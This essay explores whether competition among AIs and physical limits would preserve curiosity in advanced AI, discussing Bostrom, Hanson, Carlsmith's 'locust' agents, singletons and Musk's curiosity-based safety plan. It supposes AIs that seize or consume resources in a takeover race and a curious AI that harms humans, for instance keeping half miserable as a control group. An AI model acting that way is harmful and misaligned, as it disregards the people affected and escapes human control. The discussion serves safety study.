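Engineers will decide how curious the first powerful AIs are, but they may have much less control over later ones. If AIs can copy themselves and compete, the kind that gathers resources and makes copies fastest will become the most common. Natural selection made keas interested in strange objects, but it also removed most of the barnacle's neurons. Selection could likewise favor curiosity or remove it in a *multipolar* world, where many powerful agents compete and none is in control.

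### Why selection might remove it

Bostrom (2004) sets out the pessimistic case in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He describes "eudaemonic" agents, which spend some of their resources on things they enjoy for their own sake, including philosophy, games and scientific discovery. Other agents spend everything on growing richer and more numerous. If the two kinds compete for the same resources, the second should win.

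In Bostrom's first scenario, people copy their minds into computers. Such a mind could hire one specialist program to do its arithmetic, another to choose its words and a third to run its life. Minds that insisted on doing their own thinking would be less efficient and would lose ground to minds that outsourced it, perhaps until nobody conscious was left. In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He argues that evolution's past record of producing richer minds is weak evidence that it will continue to do so.

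He also warns against judging the future by the present, when many people have far fewer children than they could support. Anyone who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm or egg bank that accepted them, and hardly anyone does. Our desires evolved in past conditions, and human generations are too long for selection to have adapted them to the present. A population of minds in computers could double in days, so selection could adapt their desires very quickly.

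This mismatch doesn't explain why people dance and joke, because our Stone Age ancestors did many such useless things too. Bostrom considers another explanation, that some extravagance survives because it signals strength. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit enough to carry it. Rival AIs might likewise pursue grand, useless science to impress one another, much as rival nations raced to the Moon. Bostrom is sceptical. Many animal displays serve to attract mates, and AIs can reproduce by copying. An AI could also prove its strength with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect it, just as a bank checks account statements rather than clothes. And a display needn't be interesting. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

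### What a taste for discovery costs

Suppose two AIs start out the same size. One puts everything into growth and grows at a continuous rate of 1.00 per period, which multiplies its size by about 2.7 every period. The other spends 1% of its resources on research it does purely because it likes to, so it grows at 0.99.

leader's size ÷ curious agent's size = e^((1.00 − 0.99) × number of periods)

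After 100 periods the leader is 2.7 times as large. After 1,000 periods the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

But nothing could grow at that rate for 1,000 periods. It would have to become 10⁴³⁴ times its original size, and a billion galaxies contain only about 10⁵⁰ kilograms of ordinary matter. An agent that started with one kilogram would use all of that up after about 115 periods. By then the 1% has put the curious agent behind by a factor of 3.2, so it holds 24% of the total instead of half. More generally, if the leader has multiplied its size by M, and the other agent has spent a share c of its resources on curiosity,

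leader's size ÷ curious agent's size = M^c

The rate of growth drops out. What matters is how much room there was to grow.

The figure of 22,000 applies to a different situation, in which agents compete repeatedly for the same resources. If all the world's computers came up for lease each year, their number stayed the same, and AIs bid for them with the previous year's earnings, the curious AI's 1% handicap would compound and its share would fall towards zero.

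Bostrom distinguishes two ways an agent can lose. It can lose what it has and die out, or it can keep what it has while its share of a growing total shrinks. He thinks the second would also be a disaster, because most of the universe would go to agents that did nothing worthwhile with it.

### The race for the stars

The speed of light also limits exponential growth. A civilisation spreading outwards in all directions fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. If one civilisation's ships travel at 99% of the speed of another's, its sphere has 0.99³, or 97%, of the other's volume, however long both expand.

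| Share given up to curiosity | Leader's advantage after one expansion from 1 kg to 10⁵⁰ kg | After 1,000 periods of repeated competition | In volume, if ships are slower by the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 times | 2.7 times | 1.003 times |
| 1% | 3.2 times | 22,000 times | 1.03 times |
| 10% | 100,000 times | 3 × 10⁴³ times | 1.37 times |

The figures in the last column, which look very encouraging for a curious civilisation, hold only if the slower ships find something to live on when they arrive. If the first to reach a star keeps it, the slower civilisation gets only the stars it can reach first. For example, if the two start 10 light-years apart and one is 1% slower, the slower one gets a region about 1,000 light-years across before the faster one surrounds it.

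*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race. It assumes that ships travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before they arrive. Ships land at a star, build up resources there and launch more ships. If the average colony at the front could found more than one new colony, some colonists could trade the surplus for speed, for instance by launching sooner, and pull ahead. This continues until no surplus is left and, on average, only one of the ships a front-line colony launches survives to found another. A colony that kept back 1% of its resources for astronomy would then fall behind.

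Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire. Colonists who fall behind inherit their ancestors' priorities, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build anything lasting. They would also have little left to invent, because the model assumes technology has stopped improving.

Hanson expects the first wave of colonisers to skip resources that take too long to yield a return. A later wave with other priorities could live on these. It could travel at 79% of the first wave's speed and still reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49. So a civilisation that lingered at every star to study it might do quite well on what the first wave left behind. Hanson considered his neglect of such slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says the mix of personalities among our descendants in space will depend on how strongly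 they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Rivals as a reason to keep exploring

Schmidhuber expects competition to have nearly the opposite effect. In his essay for Scientific American, he calls it unrealistic that a single AI would dominate everything. He foresees a huge variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals, each adapting to fast-changing niches in what he calls "AI ecologies". An agent in these ecologies can't settle permanently on one best pattern, because its rivals keep changing what works.

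One reader of *Value is Fragile* argued that competition would preserve boredom. He said Yudkowsky's explanation of where boredom came from shows only that a mind without rivals could lack it. Parrots and dogs, which live longer and have to learn more as their surroundings change, suffer from the extreme monotony that spiders and sea urchins tolerate. He expected intelligent competitors to change everyone's surroundings constantly, so that only minds that kept learning would stay powerful. He concluded that we could stop worrying about paperclip maximizers if we made sure that competition continued. He also thought that no lineage had ever lost its intelligence after evolving it, but tapeworms and barnacles seem to be counterexamples.

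In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge pointed out that no single species of plankton has replaced all the others, even though the sunlit ocean is much the same everywhere and competition in it is ferocious. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising in beating it.

A small invented model shows how this protects variety. Suppose three designs of AI would earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 if they were rare, but each earns less as it becomes more common:

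earnings = earnings when rare − share of the population

The second term keeps the first design from taking over completely. Instead, the population settles at shares of 43%, 33% and 23%, where all three designs do equally well.

Competition can fill a world with different kinds of agent even if none of them cares about variety. Plankton, for example, are varied but not curious. This argument therefore supports the hope for a complex future much better than the hope for a curious one. Similarly, the argument about boredom shows that a competitor must keep learning, but a competitor can do that by calculating what is worth learning, without being curious.

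### Is the drive cheaper than the calculation?

Millidge thinks competition produced play and curiosity, simple drives that push learners to explore, along with affection and anger. He explains moral rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts, since working out when stealing would backfire usually takes too much computation. He accepts that AIs with enough computing power might do the whole calculation every time and never need the rules. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, a forum page that discusses the talk, made the same argument about curiosity, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The commenter also applied it to friendship, arguing that an ally who would betray you as soon as it was advantageous was never really a friend.

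Whether curious or calculating agents win should depend on whether curiosity wastes more resources than calculation uses. Suppose a curious agent uses 10% of its resources to investigate things, and half of that turns out to be useless. A calculating agent makes the same useful discoveries with 5%, but also uses some resources to decide where to look. If deciding takes 1%, the calculating agent gives up 6% of its growth, while the curious agent gives up 10%. In one expansion from a kilogram to a billion galaxies, the calculating agent ends up about 130 times as large as the curious one. If deciding takes 6%, the calculating agent gives up 11%, and the curious agent ends up 3.6 times as large as the calculating one.

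The bird that couldn't remember which corridors it had checked was in the second position, and early AIs may be too, because it is hard to estimate what an odd result might lead to. But as computation gets cheaper and AIs get better at these estimates, agents that calculate the value of exploring should gain the advantage. Clever rivals slow this shift because they are hard to predict. But they also exploit waste, and a curious agent would waste a good deal of effort on puzzles that have nothing to do with its rivals.

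### Competing first and exploring later

An agent that values discovery can postpone pursuing it until competition ends. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilisations that send out self-copying probes. One only wants to expand, while the other wants to eventually create rich and happy lives. Their probes are the same, except that the second civilisation's carry an instruction to start creating those lives once there is nowhere left to expand. Any probe able to run an interstellar expedition would already carry an enormous amount of data, so the extra instruction might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

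In an endless universe, even that difference in speed would eventually be fatal, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. But if the civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the region that the slower one reached first would be about ten trillion light-years across. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light-years out of reach, so the race would end long before the difference mattered, and the two would share the reachable universe almost equally. Hanson accepted the point but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

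*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) gave the general idea its usual name, borrowed from game theory. The idea is that an agent with better values can copy whatever a rival does to gain influence, and then use the influence differently.

A curious agent could also copy its rivals and postpone its research, but it would lose more by waiting than a paperclip maker would. It could still study mathematics ten billion years later, but not a planet's unfamiliar life if it had to take the planet apart for fuel as it expanded. An agent that loved complex things for their own sake would lose even more than one that only wanted to understand them. This strategy also requires patience, because an agent that valued each discovery slightly less for every year it had to wait would not put off its research for billions of years.

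It would also have to stay the same agent for all that time. Error-correcting codes can make copying practically perfect, so the random mutations that drive biological evolution needn't be a problem. Bostrom points out that minds also change by learning, adding new abilities and combining with other minds, and nobody can fully predict the results. He thinks ruling out such changes might require a completely static society. A curious agent would find that especially hard to accept, because it might have to avoid discovering new ways to think in order to preserve its curiosity.

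### Rivals that enjoy the race

In Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the hardest case is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. He distinguishes locusts from agents in an ordinary wasteful race. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker would rather keep the galaxy, so it would welcome an agreement that nobody burns any. A locust wants to burn the galaxy, so there is nothing to offer it in exchange for stopping. An agent that wants galaxies for something else can't copy the locust's strategy without destroying what it was competing for.

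Carlsmith lists other advantages that bad or careless agents might have. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value needn't put effort into controlling their values. An agent that acts without stopping to reflect may also reach its goal before its rivals. The second advantage matters for curiosity because a curious agent is likely to stop and look.

But he doubts that a world of locusts would be a grey, mindless mass, and he came to regret the name because it made them sound like pests. Locusts have to build spaceships and outwit other locusts, so they would keep learning and trying to become more intelligent. Their world might be a constantly changing ecosystem, much less repetitive than a universe of paperclips. One questioner doubted that they would need much intelligence, since a superintelligence might release a self-copying blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith answered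 that a blight would eventually meet smarter opponents if competition continued. Even then, a locust world would stay varied only while the locusts kept competing.

Commenters disagreed about how much locusts could take. One put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, because everything is far away and whoever arrives first can easily fortify their position. On that view, leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Curious agents would keep whatever they reached first, and once the race was over, nobody could punish them for using it for research.

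*We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) questions whether locusts would exist. It accepts that ruthless strategies would probably win among agents drawn at random from all possible minds. But it argues that because training is expensive and each model builds on earlier ones, developers will try only a tiny fraction of possible minds, and selection can work only on the kinds that exist.

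However, selection can favor ruthless AIs even if few exist at first. Suppose one AI in a million cares only about growth, and the rest spend 1% of their resources on curiosity. After a single expansion that fills a billion galaxies through steady exponential growth, the ruthless AIs would hold only about three-millionths of the total. If the same resources kept changing hands, the ruthless AIs would hold half after about 1,400 periods. In a race for unclaimed stars, a rare faster type could get ahead of the rest and claim everything beyond.

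### If one agent wins

Bostrom argues that only a *singleton*, a world with a single decision-making power at the top, could keep evolution under control permanently. That power might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody followed and enforced. Any smaller power that taxed growth to pay for philosophy would lose out to neighbours that didn't. A singleton would have no neighbours, so it could tax minds that had outsourced all their thinking and subsidise those that hadn't. It could also allow plenty of experiment, because it could step in later if something went wrong.

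A single dominant agent has no rivals to keep surprising it, so it loses the best practical reason to keep investigating. But nothing penalises it for investigating either, so if it values discovery for its own sake, it can keep exploring for as long as its resources last. If it doesn't, winning removes the pressure that might have kept it exploring anyway, and it can turn to whatever else it values.

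Having no rivals would not by itself make a singleton curious, just as captivity does not give monkeys their drive to explore. Millidge expects minds released from competition to tend to drift, mostly towards things nobody would value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on competition, at least to keep out locusts, but he warns that the constraint could itself cause stagnation and end exploration and discovery. A singleton that suppressed every dangerous newcomer might also suppress most of the interesting ones.

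If one AI does win, or a few closely related ones do, much will depend on the traits their developers gave them before the competition began. Carlsmith is now one of the people making those choices. According to Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, he works on Claude's character at Anthropic.

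## Could a curious agent run out of things to learn?

Suppose the AI that wins does value discovery for its own sake. Quite early on, it may run out of better technology to develop, and so lose most of its practical reasons to investigate anything. But it will keep learning as long as it has energy, memory and something left that it finds worth learning. Physics puts fairly definite limits on energy and memory. It is harder to say how much is worth learning, and philosophers have argued for fifty years over a version of this question about people who live forever.

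### The size of the budget

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd treated the observable universe as a computer. Quantum mechanics limits how many elementary steps a system can take per second, in proportion to its energy. From this limit, Lloyd calculated that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. That matter could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. By his generous estimate, all the computers built by about 2001 had performed fewer than 10³² operations.

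The limit is different for an agent that starts now, because it can't reach everything it can see. The space between distant galaxies is stretching at an increasing rate. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), nothing that leaves Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away. That leaves about 20 billion galaxies within reach, less than 5% of those we can observe. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of a tiny patch of sky, are already so far away that we will never see them as they are today (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). About three more galaxies become unreachable every year, and in roughly 150 billion years only our own group of 55 will still be within reach.

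Three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies pass out of reach each year. Ord calculates that a million-year delay would lose about 0.02% of the total, so an agent without rivals could stop to study whatever it passed.

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), estimated how much an agent could ever compute in one place. They imagined self-copying machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Energy can return from only the nearest eighth of the reachable volume, and the universe's expansion weakens the beams to an eighth of their strength on average, so one sixty-fourth of the energy arrives. Dividing this by the minimum energy needed to process a bit gives about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the whole future. They conclude that computing power can't keep doubling at its historical rate for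 more than 600 years.

The agent should use this budget slowly, making its observations early and leaving most of its thinking until late, when it can work from its records. Erasing a bit takes energy in proportion to the temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation as now, if anyone could build a computer that worked in such cold. But the agent will eventually be unable to see anything outside its own group of galaxies. Krauss and Starkman's *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) estimates that after a little more than two trillion years, light from anything further away will have stretched until its waves are longer than the visible universe is wide.

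### Could thinking go on for ever?

Krauss and Starkman wrote that paper to dispute Freeman Dyson's argument in *Time without end* (1979) that life could think forever on a finite store of energy. Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and could move from flesh into another form, such as a cloud of charged dust. He also assumed that a mind at half the temperature would think at half the speed. It would then use energy at a quarter of the rate, so each thought would take half as much energy. A mind that kept cooling could therefore have endless thoughts on a finite supply.

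Very cold bodies shed heat so slowly, however, that below a certain temperature the mind would warm itself up by thinking. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind would think in bursts and get rid of the heat while it slept. In his worked example,

total thoughts so far ∝ (age of the universe)^(1/4)

The total never stops growing, but the age has to increase 16-fold each time the total doubles. He estimates that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live like this forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

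Krauss and Starkman raised several objections. In an accelerating universe, the horizon gives off faint radiation that sets a minimum temperature, so the energy needed for each thought eventually stops falling. In any expanding universe, a hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and must eventually fail while nobody is awake to repair it. And a civilisation with finite memory has to erase old memories to make room for new ones, which also takes energy.

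Their most important objection for a curious agent is that any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of information. Even if it could compute without losing energy, it could perform only finitely many distinct computations, so it might go on thinking for ever but stop learning.

Dyson himself called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory" and proposed storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars, which an observer could measure ever more precisely as the universe grew. But such a memory grows only with the logarithm of time, so it would gain as much between year 10 billion and year 100 billion as between year 100 billion and year one trillion.

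In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson concluded that each side was right about a different kind of life. A digital mind of fixed size has a gap between its lowest energy state and the next one up, and it freezes once the temperature falls far enough below that gap. A dust cloud that spreads out as it cools has no such gap, and the number of states open to each grain keeps increasing. But the cloud has to grow without limit, and Ord points out that an accelerating expansion of the universe prevents this, because anything that drifts more than about 17 billion light-years away can never come back. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) also reports that Dyson's scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

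Astronomers disagree about whether the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, June 2026) reported that the acceleration was continuing. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes a survey of almost 50 million galaxies whose first three years of data suggest that dark energy is weakening. The survey team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. If dark energy faded away, the agent could reach more galaxies, but Krauss and Starkman argue that the energy and information it could collect would still be finite. Dyson thought that subjective time would also be finite if the expansion reversed and the universe collapsed.

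So the supply of thought probably ends, but not soon. Krauss and Starkman put the physical limit at 10⁵⁰ years or more.

### More patterns than anyone could list

A grid of 20 by 20 squares, each black or white, takes 400 bits to describe. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ such grids, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. An agent that used its entire budget of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits to draw a different grid each time would draw only one in 765 of them. So if any unseen pattern counts as new, an agent will never run out of new patterns, even on a grid this small.

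Nearly all of those grids look like static, though. An agent whose interest depends on learning progress, as in Schmidhuber's theory, looks for patterns that it can learn to describe more briefly, and these are rare. A description is a string of bits, and there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings of up to 100 bits, so fewer than 2.6 × 10³⁰ of the grids can have descriptions that short. The agent could devote about 5 × 10⁸⁹ bits of processing to each one. Larger grids hold more patterns, but short descriptions are scarce at every size.

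Schmidhuber's measure also limits the agent's total interest. The agent gets one unit of interest for each bit it saves by compressing its record, and it can't save more bits than the record contains. A finite record can therefore provide only a finite amount of interest.

### Laws, facts and theorems

The fundamental laws of physics may be few enough to fit on a page, but Freeman Dyson hoped that physics would prove inexhaustible in a way similar to mathematics. Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a machine could list, leaves some true statements that cannot be proved from them. According to Fallis (2004), in *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, Dyson argued years later that science must be inexhaustible because mathematics is part of it. Fallis found this strange coming from someone who insisted that theories must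 make testable predictions.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy gave a counterexample in a reply with the same title. In the Game of Life, a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off, and some patterns of cells can work as computers and copy themselves. The grid could therefore contain physicists. If they guessed the rule, their fundamental physics would be finished, but their mathematics could be the same as ours and never end.

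Knowing the rule wouldn't tell them everything that happens on the grid, and the same is true for us. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* suggests that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict from the underlying laws, even with all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ bits the universe can process. Such systems could follow laws of their own without breaking the basic ones. If so, biology might offer new principles long after particle physics was complete. The supply of individual facts would last longer still, since Ord counts at least 10²¹ stars within reach. But an agent that had studied a billion gas planets could describe most new ones in a few numbers, and by Schmidhuber's standard it would no longer find them interesting.

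Mathematics is the best candidate for an endless supply of things to learn, but Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be interesting. Yudkowsky's essay *Complex Novelty* (2008) gives the example of 845 × 109 = 92,105, which may be new to the agent but isn't very interesting. He uses it to show how mathematics might run out of interesting things to learn while still supplying new true statements.

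Yudkowsky finds some reassurance in the Busy Beaver numbers. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed number of internal states, and the Nth Busy Beaver number is the most steps an N-state machine can take before it stops, ignoring machines that never stop. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, which was only a conjecture when Yudkowsky wrote but was proved by an online collaboration in 2024. No single program can work out the whole series, so he suggests that the machines keep showing new kinds of behaviour that earlier insights don't cover. He considers this suggestive but not conclusive.

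The series also shows how soon physical limits matter. The sixth number is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below, so no computer in our universe could run the corresponding machine until it stopped. An agent could learn the number only by finding a proof that avoids running the machine and is short enough to write down. The agent will therefore run out of energy before it runs out of mathematics to learn. Nobody knows how much of the mathematics within its reach is interesting.

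### What the proofs of 2026 suggest

AI has recently been using up famous unsolved problems quickly. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. By early December, proofs by AI or with its help had also settled the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, and the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

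This shows that a stock of questions that seemed inexhaustible to people can shrink within months. But famous problems are an unusual sample, because they are the questions that people could state, cared about and couldn't answer. The speed at which they are solved is better evidence of the solver's ability than of the subject's size. Answers also raise new questions. OpenAI's proof allowed an outside force to act on the fluid, which left open what happens without one. According to Terence Tao's blog, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for that case in November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's.

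The mathematicians' reactions suggest that a problem can be solved without anyone learning much from it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields Medal winners wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. On that view, most of the learning remains to be done when nobody has absorbed a proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November that one new theorem would have been a top result of 2025, yet within days he had almost forgotten it. His forgetting seems to reflect limited attention more than a lack of new mathematics to learn.

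### Endless lives

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who took an elixir that has kept her 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has become cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies.

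Williams argued that an immortal person whose character stayed the same would eventually repeat her experiences and become bored. If her character changed enough to keep her interested, she would have little reason now to look forward to that future, because it would satisfy somebody else's desires. He considered whether intellectual inquiry might be an exception, but replied that the inquiry would have to suit the person doing it, and that someone who lost herself completely in it would no longer clearly be the one living for ever.

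John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures wear out. A man who climbs a mountain to prove he has conquered his fear of heights may not want to climb it again, but good food, music, sex and prayer stay rewarding if he spaces them out and mixes them. This is a strong reply for people, whose lives contain much besides learning, but it doesn't apply to an agent that wants only to learn, because Fischer's repeatable pleasures don't depend on finding out anything new.

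The novelist Greg Egan imagined another way to cope. In *Permutation City* (1994), the character Peer lives as software, and a program called his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written over three hundred comic operas, contributed to group theory and studied the brain for 67 years. His current passion is carving table legs, and he has made 162,329 of them.

Yudkowsky finds this passage horrifying, because the last leg taught Peer nothing that the others hadn't. One of his readers answered that the 89,402nd might contain something crawling that overturned everything Peer believed about table legs. Another pointed out that Peer hadn't run out of hard subjects, since the exoself picks his hobbies at random. If that reading is right, the example shows how easily an agent that can edit itself could do without interest, not that interest runs out.

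Yudkowsky argues that a mind needn't run out of interesting things to learn, though he concedes that learning something uses up the pleasure of learning it. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube discovers that a sequence of moves can rearrange a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some positions are impossible to reach. A second cube, or a larger one, teaches much less. A cleverer mind also learns faster, so it would get through a fixed set of puzzles sooner. But a chimpanzee can't learn anything from the cube. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy to be interesting while others become just possible, and he thinks the second group grows faster.

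A simple model shows what this depends on:

years until the supply runs out = lessons within the mind's grasp ÷ lessons it learns per year

Suppose a mind of twice the size learns twice as fast. Its supply of lessons lasts twice as long if it can grasp four times as many, but only three-quarters as long if it can grasp one and a half times as many. Yudkowsky suggests that even slow, fourfold growth would give more fun than anyone could handle. He has no proof that the supply grows that fast, and his comparison of chimpanzees with humans provides only one step to extrapolate from.

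One reader raised a difficulty that would apply especially to AIs. If minds could copy insights directly, each discovery would be new only once for the whole civilisation, and everyone would draw on the same supply of things to learn.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom, which a technologically mature civilisation could switch off, from whether a life is in fact interesting. He suggests that we may make our largest discoveries in infancy, when we find out that there is a world with other people in it. If so, most of us have been making smaller and smaller discoveries since early childhood, and we don't usually think this makes adult life worthless.

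### What an agent could do when interest fades

An agent that ran out of things to learn could forget what it knew and learn it again. If it wants to *know* things, forgetting is a loss, and it should refuse for the same reason that it would refuse to give up its curiosity. If it wants the *experience of learning*, forgetting works well, but it might make the agent repetitive despite its curiosity. The agent might find the single most rewarding lesson in the universe and relearn it over and over, in every galaxy it could reach.

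A curious agent could grow into a mind able to learn more, for as long as it has matter to grow with. But the larger mind may not care about what the smaller one cared about, which brings back Williams's dilemma. Yudkowsky expects some sadness in outgrowing one's present mind after exploring only a tiny fraction of what it could enjoy.

A curious agent that thinks at half speed would take twice as long, by an outside clock, to run out of things to learn, but it would not think or learn any more in total. Slowing down helps only if the agent uses the delay to compute at lower temperatures, where each operation can take less energy.

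It could edit out its boredom, as Peer did. A forum post, *Against Against Boredom*, objects to this with a model of an agent that feels

reward = change in the number of futures open to it + c

where c is a fixed number. For humans c seems to be negative, so that standing still hurts and drives us to look for something better. Making c positive would give the agent endless bliss without improving its situation at all. But the post is a better argument for an agent that still has something to find. A commenter replied that once growth has almost stopped, the little that remains to gain may be worth less than the bliss.

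The agent could also stop. An agent that wanted only knowledge would have no particular reason to either keep existing or die once it had learned all it could. The simulated information-seeker wandered at random when it had nothing left to learn in its maze. Few agents are likely to want only knowledge, though. One that also slightly liked paperclips might ignore them for billions of years while there was plenty to discover. As the remaining lessons became more trivial, its liking for paperclips would eventually outweigh its interest in learning, and it would turn whatever matter it had left into paperclips.

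## Would a curious AI care about what interests humans?

An AI could keep learning for billions of years while studying only questions that would bore any person. A stone has the same mass whoever weighs it, but whether it is interesting depends on what the observer already knows and which differences they notice.

### What counts as new

Learning uses up interest, which is why the lamp on a timer could never interest the electrician who installed it.

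How finely an observer sorts things can matter even more. A typical computer screen can show about 16.8 million colours. Imagine a video game that takes ten minutes to play and paints one wall a different colour each time. Most people would say it was the same game the second time they played, but someone who counted every shade as a new game could play day and night for 319 years before the first repeat. If the game repainted two walls, the first repeat would take more than five billion years.

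Yudkowsky imagines aliens who would be happy with a game as long as its pixels changed shade. *In Praise of Boredom* also describes aliens who get bored much more easily than we do. They might look at one day in the life of one human and never bother with the rest of us. Their civilisation would seem chaotic to us, because nobody would stay with a game long enough to get good at it. An alien who gave up every game after an hour could play 10,000 games in 10,000 hours and still be a beginner at all of them.

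Both kinds of alien like novelty, but neither would make a world that people found interesting. Yudkowsky thinks two civilisations would find each other worth visiting if their ideas of novelty were similar enough. Each new work of alien art would then seem skilful by a standard we recognised, yet unlike anything we had seen. So to care about what interests humans, an AI would have to be curious and also sort things into roughly the categories we do.

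### Musk's plan

Musk has proposed relying on an AI's curiosity to keep people safe. In an online talk about his new company xAI, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than no humanity, because all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together are probably less interesting than we are (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He preferred this approach to programming an AI with morality, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

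Musk wants engineers to build curiosity into AI deliberately, so the plan could work even if most AIs would otherwise be incurious. But it requires a curious AI to keep people around and treat them in a way they could endorse.

Musk developed the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcasters John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if machines had a million times as much intelligence as living things, it would be foolish to assume that humans could control them, so he puts his hopes in their values. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see where humanity went. Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, but we aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that we have set up protected zones for chimpanzees, although we could have exterminated them.

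Musk made the argument again in August, in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson that aired in October. He said that an AI curious about life and the universe might prefer to see humanity keep developing and settle other planets, according to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. He told Patel that he was talking only about probabilities, and that trying was better than not trying.

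Musk's best argument is about how little the AI would gain by getting rid of us. It could build slightly more robots, all much the same, and it would lose everything it might have learned from people. This argument assumes diminishing returns, and with them it can be surprisingly strong. Suppose an AI controls all of the Sun's light, and its interest in each kind of thing grows with the square root of the light it devotes to that kind:

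total interest = √(share of light used for robots) + h × √(share of light left to people)

If interest grows with the square root of the light used, and people are h times as interesting as robots, the AI should leave Earth alone even when h is only one ninety-thousandth. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Leaving that light to people lowers the AI's interest from robots by a quarter of a billionth and raises its interest from people by h × 0.000022. But if interest grew in direct proportion to the light, the AI would keep people only if they were more interesting than robots.

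### Better uses for our atoms

Musk's critics say he compares us with the wrong things. Patel asked whether people were the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk replied that we are more interesting than rocks. Patel pointed out that we might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn us into. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would feel fascination at all. If it did, they say, it could build other minds to study, and for almost any set of values the most fascinating minds would not be human. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why an AI that found identical robots dull wouldn't make them different from one another.

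The square-root model is a partial answer to these objections, because the AI could build its fascinating minds elsewhere and still keep us. If it knew of a million kinds of robot, each as interesting as people, it would do best to give people about a millionth of the Sun's light, which is 2,000 times as much as Earth receives now. With more than two billion such kinds, our share would fall below what Earth receives, and a superintelligence that could design minds might have little trouble thinking of that many. Whether it kept us would also depend on how it sorted things into kinds, since an AI that counted all apes as one kind might keep chimpanzees instead of us.

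An AI could also be very interested in people without wanting them to be happy. Alexander points out in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally made colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, and then gone back to experiments such as timing how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. Shin was reminded of a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it tortures for entertainment or revenge.

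Musk's chimpanzee example doesn't help his case much either. Chimpanzees are endangered in the wild despite the reserves, and American laboratories were still experimenting on captive ones in the 2010s because they are so similar to us.

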